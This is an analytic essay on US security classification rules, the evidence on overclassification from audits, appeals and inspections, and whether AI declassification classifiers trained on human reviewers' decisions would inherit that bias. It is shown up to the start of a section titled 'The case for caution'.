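# Would AI Classifiers Trained on Human Judgments Inherit Government Overclassification?

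## How does information become secret, and how would an AI learn to judge it?

Governments use security classification to limit who may read information whose release could harm their defence or foreign relations. In the United States, officials mark such information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and people may read it only if they have official clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need it for their work. Overclassification means classifying information that needs no protection, marking information at too high a level, or keeping it classified for too long.

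Agencies have begun to use AI to help decide what stays secret. *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) reported that the State Department had trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and was using them to largely automate the review of old diplomatic cables. If those reviewers kept too much secret, the models may have learned to do the same.

### The test and the three levels

President Barack Obama signed the present classification rules, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), in December 2009. An executive order is a President's directive to the agencies, and a later President can replace it without Congress. Such orders govern almost the whole system, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) for the Knight First Amendment Institute; the main exception is nuclear weapons information, which a statute governs. White House staff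 began to overhaul the rules in 2022 but produced no new policy, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system from within the National Archives. In August 2026, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), its director still described the 2009 order as the source of the rules.

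Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official holds written authority to classify.
- The government owns, produced or controls the information.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, among them military plans, intelligence sources and foreign relations.
- The official judges that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and can identify or describe that damage.

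The expected damage also determines the classification level. Plain "damage" makes information Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. The order defines damage broadly, as harm to national defence or foreign relations, but does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave". Two officials can therefore apply the same test to the same paragraph in good faith and choose different levels.

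On paper, the rules favour openness when officials are in doubt. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower. Nobody may classify information to hide lawbreaking or to spare an agency embarrassment. However, officials must presume that unauthorised disclosure of information received in confidence from a foreign government would cause damage, and diplomatic cables contain a lot of such information.

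### Original decisions, derivative decisions and guides

Original classification is an authorised official's first decision that a piece of information is secret. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO counted 1,661 posts with that authority across 19 agencies. Derivative classification carries that decision over into new documents. Anyone who summarises or restates classified material for their work may do this without the authority to classify information themselves. The last government-wide count, cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recorded 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, a ratio of more than 800 derivative decisions to each original one. That ratio is rough, because the agencies' data were so poor that ISOO then stopped publishing the figures. Even so, a single mistaken original decision can reappear in many documents.

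The link between the two is the classification guide, an agency's written list of which kinds of information are secret, at what level and for how long. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that more than two thousand guides were in use in January 2010. In 2024, ISOO inspected nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and found faults in eight. Two did not give the level for each item. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide.

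### The life of one cable

In an invented example, a political officer at an American embassy writes a cable to Washington in March 2012 about a dispute over a port. The first paragraph summarises the local newspapers, the second reports what a deputy minister said about the port in private, and the third draws on a CIA report.

The officer has no original classification authority and works from existing classification decisions. Paragraph one is unclassified. Suppose that the State Department's guide lists private remarks by foreign officials as Confidential for ten years, and that the CIA report is marked Secret until 2037. The officer marks each paragraph accordingly. The cable as a whole takes the higher level and, under the order, the longest duration among its sources. Under the guide alone, the deputy minister's remarks would have become unclassified in 2022, but they are now in a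 document that stays classified until 2037.

The 25-year rule applies at the end of 2037. Classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on 31 December of the 25th year after their creation, even if no one has reviewed them, unless the agency exempts them. Agencies therefore send reviewers through the files before the deadline. The order allows nine grounds for exempting a record, or part of it, and so keeping it secret. The standard is stricter than in 2012, because release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected to" cause one of the listed harms, such as serious harm to relations with a foreign government. A reviewer could therefore be wrong to exempt paragraph two in 2037 even if the officer was right to classify it in 2012.

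The State Department cannot release paragraph three itself, so the reviewer flags it for referral to the CIA, which must make its own decision. Under the order, if an agency does not answer within a year of a referral from the National Declassification Center, a unit of the National Archives, its information is declassified. Harper's account for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a much less orderly process, in which agencies refer records on to one another, releases stall for decades, and the CIA overrules declassifications that the State Department has approved. The two accounts are compatible because the order's one-year rule applies only to referrals from the Center, not to those that agencies make to one another after a public request.

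Suppose the State Department releases paragraph one of the cable and exempts paragraph two, while the CIA exempts paragraph three. The exempt text can stay secret until 2062, 50 years after the cable's date, or longer if it would identify a human source or the agency wins a further extension.

A historian who wants paragraph two can ask for a mandatory declassification review, which obliges the agency to look at a specific document again. If the agency refuses, and refuses again on internal appeal, the historian can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). The panel has one senior official each from the National Archives, the Justice, State and Defense Departments, the National Security Advisor's staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A CIA representative joins when the CIA's information is at stake. Only the President can overturn the panel's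 rulings, and agencies must write them into their guides. The process is slow, and ISOO reported more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline to respond.

ISCAP also approves or rejects the exemptions that agencies propose for the 25-year review. ISOO oversees the classification system as a whole. It issues binding directives, inspects agencies and reports to the President each year, and its director can require an agency to declassify information that the agency classified in violation of the order. The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) can only advise the President and Congress. Klein quotes its warning of a "tsunami of digital information". Barack Obama's presidential library holds 250 terabytes of digital records, compared with 4 in Bill Clinton's, and much of this material will come due for review at 25 years.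 This volume is the main argument for using AI.

### Freedom of information is a separate regime

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It has nine exemptions of its own. One covers properly classified information, and the others protect interests such as personal privacy, trade secrets and internal deliberation. A requester can sue over a refusal, whereas the executive order on classification creates no right enforceable in court.

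The same offices handle declassification and freedom of information requests. Of the 1,384 full-time posts that agencies reported to ISOO as mainly concerned with declassification in 2024, freedom of information requests took up 539, more than any other task. But an agency may declassify a paragraph and still withhold it because it describes a private citizen's illness. A model trained on freedom of information files would therefore learn from many passages marked "withheld" that never had anything to do with national security.

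### Three ways to build a classifier

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as "declassify" and "exempt". The oldest way to build one is to train it on past yes-or-no decisions, as the State Department did. Developers collect cables that people have already reviewed. Each comes with a label, the recorded human decision that the model must predict. The model turns the text of a cable into a score between 0 and 1, and a training program compares the score with the label (1 for exempt, 0 for declassify) and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the two closer. After many thousands of cables the score for a new text *x* approximates a probability:

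score(*x*) ≈ P(a reviewer would exempt *x*)

This procedure does not measure damage to national security, so the model learns about damage only to the extent that reviewers' decisions reflected it. But the method is fast. Klein put the State Department's total at more than 450,000 cables by August 2024.

Preference training uses comparisons instead. A reviewer sees two outputs for the same cable and picks the better one. One version might black out all of paragraph two, and the other only the deputy minister's name. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score outputs, and developers then adjust the main model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Klein describes tools that would propose redactions for a person to consider. Every time that person accepted or changed a proposal, the agency would gain a record of a preference, even if it had not set out to collect one.

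The remaining method is to give a language model the written rules, meaning the text of the order and the relevant guide, along with the cable, and ask which entries apply. The Navy has looked at something like this, according to Federal News Network's *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification*, and the Air Force apparently has too. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* (2026) describes a planned Automated Classification Management Environment that would manage the order, its implementing regulation and digital versions of the guides. The Pentagon has since chosen that system for a department-wide trial. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a first small deployment was due within six months and that, if it succeeded, the system would become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the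 department's original classification decisions. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which models it would use, so it is unclear whether they will also learn from past decisions.

Written rules still depend on human judgment, because officials with classification authority wrote the guides. A guide that covers too much will make the model withhold too much, and where an entry gives no reason, the model has to rely on its earlier training. The advantage of using guides is that developers can update the model faster. When ISCAP overturns a decision and an agency rewrites its guide, developers can give the model the new text that day, while a model trained on old labels keeps reflecting the old practice until developers retrain it. Developers can also combine the methods, for example by training the model on past decisions and supplying the guide.

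### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Suppose a model gives paragraph two of the cable a score of 0.7. The agency must also choose a threshold, the score above which it treats the output as a decision to withhold. Paragraph two stays secret if the threshold is 0.5 but is released if the threshold is 0.8, even though the model and its score haven't changed. Officials therefore partly determine how cautious the system is when they choose the threshold.

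If the system withholds the deputy minister's remarks when they are harmless by 2037, that is a false positive. Releasing them when they would still do real damage is a false negative, and this failure to protect damaging information is called underclassification.

These definitions assume that someone knows whether the remarks are harmless. Developers usually know only what the reviewer decided, so they count errors against the label. Wherever the reviewer was wrong, the count comes out backwards:

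| Does paragraph two still need protection? | Reviewer's label | Model's output | Counted against the label | Counted against the order's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Withhold | Withhold | Correct | False positive |
| No | Withhold | Release | False negative | Correct |
| Yes | Release | Release | Correct | False negative |
| Yes | Release | Withhold | False positive | Correct |

When reviewers withhold paragraphs that need no protection, a model that copies their mistakes can score higher than one that makes none. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a model decides as human reviewers did. Suppose reviewers withheld 300 of 1,000 paragraphs, 60 of those 300 needed no protection, and the reviewers made no other mistakes. A model that matched every decision would have an agreement rate of 100 per cent, but it would withhold 60 paragraphs unnecessarily,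 a fifth of everything it withheld. A model that applied the order's test perfectly would release those 60 and score 94 per cent.

Whether a model has inherited overclassification therefore depends on how it treats harmless records, both those that reviewers withheld and those they released, which a high agreement rate doesn't reveal. A model that withholds the same 60 harmless paragraphs as the reviewers has copied their overclassification. A model that releases some of those paragraphs and withholds no other harmless ones has reduced it. A model that withholds all 60, along with harmless paragraphs that the reviewers released, has increased it.

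## How often do officials classify wrongly?

No reliable figure exists for the share of all classified information that needs no protection. The evidence consists of one large audit, three decades of appeal results, some inspections, and estimates by people who worked in the system. The audit is the most relevant to AI because it covered declassification review, the same kind of work that produced the State Department's training labels.

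### The 2006 audit

In January 2006, researcher Matthew Aid gave the National Archives 15 examples of historical records that had disappeared from its open shelves, which led to an investigation by ISOO. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) identified ten efforts since 1995 in which agencies, or the Archives' own staff, had searched public records again for secrets. In total, they had withdrawn at least 25,315 records.

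ISOO's auditors sampled 1,353 of these and checked each against the executive order then in force and the agencies' declassification guides. They judged 64 per cent appropriate for continued classification, 24 per cent inappropriate and 12 per cent questionable. ISOO's director, William Leonard, stressed that trained classifiers with the latest guides had made these decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* quotes his statement that they "got it clearly right only 64% of the time".

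The auditors judged a record's withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the information in it clearly met the standard, so a single secret name could justify withdrawing a whole document. Of the CIA's 2005 withdrawals that ISOO approved, about 45 per cent involved records that were secret only because a CIA official's name was on the list of recipients. Counting wrongly withheld paragraphs instead of records could therefore have produced a much higher figure.

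The inappropriate group included records with nothing secret in them, but also records that an agency had reclassified without following the rules, whatever they contained. ISOO put all 134 records from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in this group on procedural grounds alone. The results varied widely from one effort to another:

| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
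|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA (State Department intelligence files) | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA (records that a researcher had put online) | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| FEMA | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

ISOO calculated its overall percentages by pooling these samples without weighting them. FEMA's records make up a tenth of the sample but only about half of one per cent of all withdrawals, while the Air Force accounts for some 70 per cent of withdrawals but less than a third of the sample. Weighting each result by the number of records withdrawn gives about 71 per cent appropriate, 17 per cent questionable and 12 per cent inappropriate. This halves the inappropriate share, but questionable and inappropriate withdrawals together still make up nearly three in ten.

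Even the weighted figures are not an error rate for the whole classification system. Reviewers had withdrawn these records because they suspected the records contained secrets, and ISOO did not sample the records that the same reviewers had left on the shelves. The auditors also relied on the agencies' own guides, so a record covered by an overly broad guide would usually have passed. The Air Force had revised its guide several times, each time allowing more declassification, so some of its withdrawals were acceptable when reviewers made them but not by the time of the audit. In a message attached to the findings, ISOO's director argued that they reflected problems in "the classification system as a whole" (ISOO, 2006). This is the judgment of an experienced director, but the sample cannot prove it.

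### Mistakes with a pattern

Many of the errors involved recognisable kinds of record. The clearest case is the CIA's search of the State Department's intelligence files. When the CIA reviewed the first group of records it had selected, it proposed to keep less than 1 per cent secret in full and 68 per cent secret in part, and to release the other 32 per cent. It then withheld the whole group, along with about as many unclassified records. The CIA acknowledged doing this to obscure which records it was trying to protect.

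In the same files, ISOO found many records that the CIA had withdrawn only because they contained the word "intelligence", even though they didn't mention the CIA. Air Force reviewers made more mistakes about information belonging to the 20 or more other agencies whose material they came across than about the intelligence sources that had prompted their search. These errors are systematic rather than random, because they recur on particular kinds of documents. If a model had been trained on the CIA's withdrawals, its training data would have included roughly 1,500 records labeled "withhold" that the CIA knew were unclassified.

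### Different answers about the same document

Reviewers also contradict one another, and sometimes their own agency. FEMA cleared its 134 records for release in 1994. In 2002 it reviewed them again and decided that two were classified in full and 132 in part. The second review came after the attacks of September 2001, when archivists were searching for material that might help terrorists, so the officials may have had new reasons for concern. The CIA had less excuse in 2005, when it withdrew 28 records that, according to the auditors, it had apparently already released under the Freedom of Information Act. Nearly all the records it withdrew because of a name contained one of two names, one of which the CIA had already declassified elsewhere.

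Even the auditors and the agencies seem to have disagreed. Staff at the Kennedy Library had picked out 612 records they thought other agencies should review. By the time of the audit, those agencies had ruled on 269, releasing 156 in full and 88 in part and keeping 25 secret. Yet ISOO's auditors judged 98 per cent of their sample of the library's withdrawals appropriate to keep classified. The agencies may have chosen to release information that the rules would have let them keep secret, or the sample may have contained few of the records they released.

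It is also not unusual for the CIA to overrule the State Department, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. These cases show that a record's label can depend on who reviewed it and when. They can't be used to estimate how often reviewers disagree, because the documents are not a random sample.

### Evidence of underclassification

The 2006 audit is also evidence of the opposite error, releasing information that should have stayed classified. Every record in the sample had been open to the public, and 64 per cent contained information that ISOO thought should still be classified. Much of it had come out in the first years of automatic declassification, when reviewers sometimes misread their guidance or failed to recognise another agency's secrets. The serious releases included 4,449 records that the Air Force withdrew to protect sensitive intelligence sources and methods.

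Such releases seem to have been rare for the amount of material. In 2002, a team of experienced National Archives reviewers checked nearly 200,000 pages that Kennedy Library staff had handled in the 1990s. The team flagged 405 documents, and the responsible agencies found classified information in 80 of them. The CIA searched about 50,000 pages for its 2005 withdrawals and removed 254 records. By then, agencies had declassified more than a billion pages in just over ten years. These searches covered selected files and looked for particular kinds of secret, so they don't give a general rate of underclassification either. ISOO also thought that many of the withdrawals did little to limit the damage, especially when the information had already been published elsewhere, and that some drew attention to the records the agencies wanted to hide.

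### What happens on appeal

Agencies release most of the pages people ask them to review again. In fiscal year 1988, they kept 9 per cent of the pages they processed under mandatory declassification review entirely secret, according to ISOO's *1988 Annual Report*. The share was 6 per cent in 1995, according to ISOO, and the totals in its *1996 Annual Report* and *1998 Annual Report* work out at 10 and 18 per cent. Most of the other pages had presumably stayed classified until someone asked for them, although many could have been properly classified when officials wrote them.

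ISCAP hears appeals about information that agencies still refuse to release. It reports that in its first year it fully upheld the agency on only one of 34 documents. The later figures come from ISCAP (1998), further ISCAP announcements in 1999 and 2000, Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) and ISOO's report for fiscal year 2024. All the rows except the last are running totals since May 1996.

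| Decisions up to | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1997 | 34 | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| April 1998 | 96 | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| 1999 | 161 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| September 2000 | about 220 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| September 2015 | over 2,400 | about 29% | about 46% | about 25% |
| Fiscal year 2024 only | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

So the panel has released additional material from at least three-quarters of the documents it has ruled on. That is strong evidence that agencies withhold too much of what people appeal, but it does not mean that three-quarters of all classified documents are overclassified, because requesters choose which documents to appeal and are likely to pick those they think they can win. According to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), a small group of researchers dominates the appeals process. Most of the early cases involved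 papers from presidential libraries, which are old and of obvious historical interest.

Partial release is also an imprecise measure, because a document counts as partly released whether the panel declassifies one sentence or all but one. In fiscal year 2024, the panel declassified 20 documents in full and six in part, but the 20 made up only 140 of the 436 pages it reviewed, while the six made up 258.

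Some reversals may result more from delay than from error. One appeal that the panel decided in 2024, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, has a case number from 2014. The agency's refusal may have been wrong from the start, or the information may have lost its sensitivity during the wait. Under the procedures in ISOO (2026), requesters can also go to the panel when an agency fails to answer within its deadline, and the panel may send such cases back for a decision. More than half the cases waiting in August 2026 were of this kind. A ruling on one of them would not reverse anything, because the agency never answered.

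The panel can also be wrong. It decides by majority vote, and its members come from the government, most from departments that classify information. Its rulings are probably better evidence than the refusals it reviews, because it compares practice across agencies and only the President can overrule it. But its rulings can't establish whether a release would have caused damage.

### Wrong markings and wrong decisions

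Inspectors produce the most recent figures, but most of these measure marking errors rather than wrong decisions about what to classify. A marking error is a fault in the classification details written on a document, such as a missing source. The document may still be classified at the right level, whereas a wrong decision keeps harmless information secret or exposes harmful information.

In fiscal year 2024 ISOO reviewed 161 classified documents during five agency inspections and found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent. The most common problem was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Other documents gave the wrong classifier, source or duration. A wrong duration can also be overclassification, because it may keep information secret for too long. ISOO's inspectors check whether documents are over- or underclassified, but the 34 per cent covers every kind of problem they found,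 and the office published no separate rate for wrong classification decisions.

The documents were also atypical. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' classified information and produced little of their own, and the inspectors had trouble finding enough documents to review. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most turned out to be email replies or forwards.

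The same caution applies to the faults ISOO found in eight of the nine classification guides it reviewed that year. Two guides lacked a signature or did not name the right classification authority, which need not affect anyone's decision. One did not properly specify when to declassify information, which could easily lead to excessive secrecy. At one agency, the guide met the rules, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed used it or knew it existed.

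To get better evidence, Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which required inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to assess whether their agencies followed the classification rules and to look for practices that caused persistent misclassification. The Pentagon's first review was the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013). The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticised it as superficial. The inspectors had no generally accepted definition of overclassification, and they mostly examined how officials classified information rather than whether they should have classified it.

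When the inspectors followed up in December 2016, the Pentagon had fully carried out two of their 13 recommendations and partly carried out the other 11, according to The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*. Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022) reported that the inspector general was still finding inconsistent classification guides. He warned of both over- and underclassification and wanted Pentagon components to account for all their guides and review them immediately.

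The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reached a milder conclusion: he "did not find indications of widespread misclassification", as Courthouse News reported. DOJ OIG (2013) did describe documents that officials had incorrectly classified and marked, and blamed weak standards, poor training and a shortage of automated marking tools. In one case, an FBI official classified a terrorist watch list that should have been public, following a habit from an earlier job at another intelligence agency. Another official classified references to unclassified laws. Horowitz's finding is a reason not to assume that every agency overclassifies as much as the worst ones do.

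### Insiders' estimates

The highest figures in the debate are opinions. Goitein (2023), in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, her testimony to a Senate committee, collected several of them:

- In 1970 a Pentagon advisory task force under the scientist Frederick Seitz thought that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could usefully fall by as much as 90 per cent.
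- Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under Ronald Reagan, estimated that only 10 per cent of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets".
- Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official under George W. Bush, put overclassification at 50 per cent in 2004.
- Porter Goss, who led the CIA, gave no number but said that "we overclassify very badly".

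Goitein, who works at the Brennan Center for Justice and argues for less secrecy, describes no sample or method behind these figures. The figures also measure different things. Seitz's task force considered only technical information, and much of what it wanted to release may have met the legal test for classification. But the people who gave these estimates had wide access to secrets, and their agreement is some evidence that the problem is large.

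The gap between the officials' estimates and the audit may be smaller than it looks. ISOO approved a record if any part of it was secret, while an official who says that half of all classification is unnecessary may be thinking of individual facts or paragraphs. For example, in a 2006 cable cited in Goitein's testimony, an American diplomat who had attended a wedding in Dagestan, in southern Russia, described which family holds a reception on which day. That paragraph was marked Confidential. The example proves that absurd decisions happen, but not that they are common.

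### Is secrecy increasing?

ISOO's old counts of classification decisions are the only long series, and they rose and fell over time. Officials made 10.4 million original and derivative decisions in 1988, the lowest total ISOO had reported up to then. The count had fallen to 3.6 million by 1995 and risen to 7.3 million by 1998. It reached 15.6 million in 2004 and fell to 14.2 million in 2005, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification*. By 2017 it was about 49 million.

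Officials made about 2.5 million original decisions in 1988 but 58,501 in 2017, so all the growth in the total came from derivative decisions. That growth could mean that officials were classifying more facts, or only that they were repeating the same facts in more emails. A single agency could also move the total. The CIA's count roughly doubled in 1996, which accounted for most of that year's 62 per cent rise.

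These are counts of decisions, not of mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 2006 that ISOO's figures provided no way to tell what fraction of the decisions was unjustified. The number of secrets could triple without any change in the error rate, though the number of unnecessary secrets would then triple too.

The evidence suggests that error rates have stayed high rather than risen steadily. A Pentagon committee warned in 1956 that overclassification had "reached serious proportions", and Goitein lists similar findings from seven more official bodies between 1957 and 2004. ISCAP upheld agencies on about a fifth of documents both in its first four years and in 2024. This gives no sign of change, but the comparison is weak because the 2024 figure rests on 33 documents and the mix of cases has changed. Nobody has repeated the 2006 audit on a comparable set of records,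 so it can't show whether the error rate has changed.

ISOO has published no government-wide count of decisions since the one for 2017, and its announcements from July to early September 2026 include no annual report for fiscal year 2025 (ISOO, 2026). The public figures are too sparse to show whether officials have become more or less secretive since 2017.

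## Why do officials lean toward secrecy?

Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, but in practice they tend to classify it. The standard explanation comes from the 1997 report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, a bipartisan body that Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. *Rethinking Classification*, part of that report, says that officials classify "more by rote than by reason" and don't give the costs of secrecy the same weight as its benefits. Agencies said they practised risk management, which concentrates protection on the most important secrets, but they mostly practised risk avoidance, which tries to prevent every possible loss. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) pointed out that advocates of risk management rarely give examples of information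 that they would release and a risk avoider would classify, which weakens this diagnosis.

In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, Goitein and Shapiro (2011) looked to officials' incentives to explain overclassification. They found many reasons to classify information and almost none to leave it unclassified. Their evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

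### Blame for leaks

In 1956 the Pentagon's Coolidge Committee observed that superiors may severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely criticise anyone for over-protecting it, so subordinates "play safe". A House subcommittee made the same point in 1958, as did the 9/11 Commission in 2004. *Excessive Secrecy in Democracies*, a comparative article, describes similar incentives in the European Union and key NATO allies.

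Under the rules, American officials can lose their jobs for overclassifying, even through negligence. Goitein and Shapiro knew of nobody who had lost a job this way, and Goitein still knew of nobody when she testified in 2023. Agencies seldom look for offenders. According to her testimony, ISOO found in 2017 that almost a quarter of the relevant agencies did not review their own classified documents at all. The imbalance in penalties is well documented, but no one has measured how much extra classification it causes.

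A simple model shows how it could cause a lot. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a piece of information does harm, *L* the cost of a harmful release, or leak, and *C* the cost of needless secrecy. Release has an expected cost of *pL*. Secrecy is needless only if release would have been harmless, so classifying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. An official who wants the lower cost classifies when

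*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or, rearranged, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a leak would do the official 99 units of harm, by damaging a career, and needless secrecy would do the official 1 unit. The cut-off is 1/100, so the official classifies anything with more than a 1 per cent risk. If the harms to society as a whole are 80 for a leak and 20 for needless secrecy, the cut-off rises to 20 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and only the ratio between the two harms affects the cut-off.

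If 1,000 paragraphs each carry a 5 per cent risk of harm, releasing them all would do harm in about 50 cases, a loss to society of 4,000. Classifying them all would keep about 950 harmless paragraphs secret, a loss to society of 19,000. But the official would lose 4,950 by releasing them and only 950 by classifying them, so even an honest official who estimates every risk correctly will classify all 1,000.

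Secrecy can harm society by weakening security. The 9/11 Commission thought that excessive secrecy had stopped agencies from sharing information before the attacks. In 2008, former ISOO director William Leonard proposed that officials who classify information be required to compare the security damage from withholding it with the damage from disclosing it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *New "Balancing Test" Proposed for Use in Classifying Information* (2008).

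Officials may also overestimate *p*. Analysts at the research organisation RAND, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, set out four conditions for classifying anything: classification must reduce what reaches the adversary, the information must change what the adversary knows, that knowledge must affect a decision, and the decision must damage the United States. If each condition has an even chance of being met once the previous ones are, *p* is about 6 per cent, which is well below society's cut-off in the example but well above the official's.

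### Copying an earlier marking

Most people who mark documents never estimate a risk, because they are carrying over someone else's decision. The Moynihan Commission put these derivative decisions at 94 per cent of all classification decisions over the previous six years, and in 2017 the share was above 99 per cent.

In the invented cable about the port, the guide might have been wrong from the start to make the deputy minister's remarks Confidential. Colleagues who quote the remarks in new documents would then repeat the mistake, even though they were following the rules, and nobody would ask again whether the remarks could do any harm. If five people quoted the original cable, five more quoted each of their documents, and so on, 780 more documents would contain the mistake after four rounds (5 + 25 + 125 + 625).

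Copying can also increase the total amount of secrecy without anyone making a new judgment. The cable is Secret as a whole, but its first paragraph, which summarizes the local newspapers, is unclassified. If the officer forgets to mark each paragraph separately, the next writer sees only "Secret" at the top of the page and may put the newspaper summary into a new Secret document. Goitein and Shapiro cite a year in which ISOO found that nearly a third of the documents it reviewed lacked proper paragraph markings.

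Corrections don't spread as easily. In another year, ISOO found that 18 per cent of documents did not name a classifier or source, and a further 14 per cent cited "multiple sources" without a list of them that anyone could find. If an agency later declassifies the deputy minister's remarks, it may be unable to trace the copies.

The counts are strong evidence that copying accounts for most classification, and the marking faults show that many copies are hard to trace. Neither shows what proportion of the copied decisions were wrong when first made.

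### Vague guides and too little time

Some classification guides are so vague that derivative classifiers have to use their own discretion, which they are not supposed to do. Goitein quotes a 2005 State Department guide on disputes that the United States might mediate. It called for secrecy whenever disclosure could stir up a dispute, "inflame emotions, or otherwise prejudice U.S. interests". Almost any frank cable about a border dispute could meet that standard.

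The Moynihan Commission found that many classification guides ran to hundreds of pages, that some contradicted one another, and that some did not account for information that was already public. A 1947 law also made the head of the CIA responsible for protecting intelligence "sources and methods", but neither that law nor any executive order up to 1997 defined the terms. Agencies sometimes stretched them to cover books, newspapers and broadcasts, reasoning that what an analyst reads reveals the analyst's methods. This evidence is better than anecdote because anyone can read a declassified guide and see how much its wording leaves open.

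Busy officials classify documents out of habit. Former staff of the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted to a study group that, when pressed for time, they had classified virtually everything they wrote before a decision. When the Moynihan Commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials." One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives because the person who signed it was under cover, although the whole memo would have been unclassified without the name.

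Software can make the habit worse. Goitein and Shapiro describe classified computer systems with a drop-down menu that has the classification level already filled in. The Moynihan Commission reported the opposite effect at the National Security Council, where staff could not send or print an internal email until they had certified whether it needed classification. A former official credited this requirement with part of a recent fall in classification there. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that software defaults affect how much officials classify.

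Time pressure also affects declassification, the source of the State Department's training labels. According to Goitein, agencies often review old records on a "pass-fail" basis. A reviewer who finds one exempt word stops reading and withholds the whole document, which usually waits until the 50-year review. Between 2010 and 2017, agencies declassified 41 to 55 per cent of what they reviewed each year. The rest must include some documents that reviewers could have released with a few words blacked out, though the published rates don't show how many.

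ISOO's inspections confirm that officials often skip steps. In 2009 ISOO visited 15 agencies, and at three-quarters of them it found discrepancies in more than half the documents. These discrepancies don't show how often haste led to too much secrecy rather than too little.

### Influence and embarrassment

Classifying a document can help it get read. Goitein and Shapiro quote a general who said he read only documents marked "Top Secret", and a retired intelligence official who noticed that unclassified papers went to the bottom of the pile and that their authors' reputations suffered.

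Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found that people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another of their experiments, which the security writer Bruce Schneier describes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, people read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether to stop a sale of fighter jets. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as previously classified, and most people thought that paper was more accurate and better reasoned. So officials who want attention have a reason to classify, but the experiments didn't test whether they act on it.

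Agencies can also use secrecy against one another. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had moved some of its most sensitive information to a higher classification level so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it. Rodney McDaniel, a Reagan official, thought that only a tenth of classification was legitimate and that as much as 90 per cent was meant to protect bureaucratic turf.

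Others blame fear of embarrassment. As Solicitor General, Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He later wrote that classifiers' main concern was avoiding embarrassment. The Moynihan Commission's *Chairman's Foreword* quotes Senator John Kerry, who had read thousands of pages about prisoners of war and missing soldiers. He thought that officials had more often than not kept those pages classified "to hide negative political information, not secrets".

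A few officials have put the motive in writing. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told colleagues to mark as secret any papers about experiments on humans that might turn public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In the 1960s an FBI official explained that he had marked a memo about the wiretapping of Martin Luther King "Top Secret" to reduce the chance that someone would leak it to King. The current order's ban on such concealment depends on the official's intent, and an official can nearly always suggest some security risk as well.

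These papers show that concealment happens, but nobody knows how often, and experienced insiders disagree about whether protecting turf or avoiding embarrassment is the stronger motive. Embarrassment probably matters less at the 25-year review, because many of the officials involved have retired by then, but a reviewer can still get into trouble for releasing a real secret.

### The case for caution

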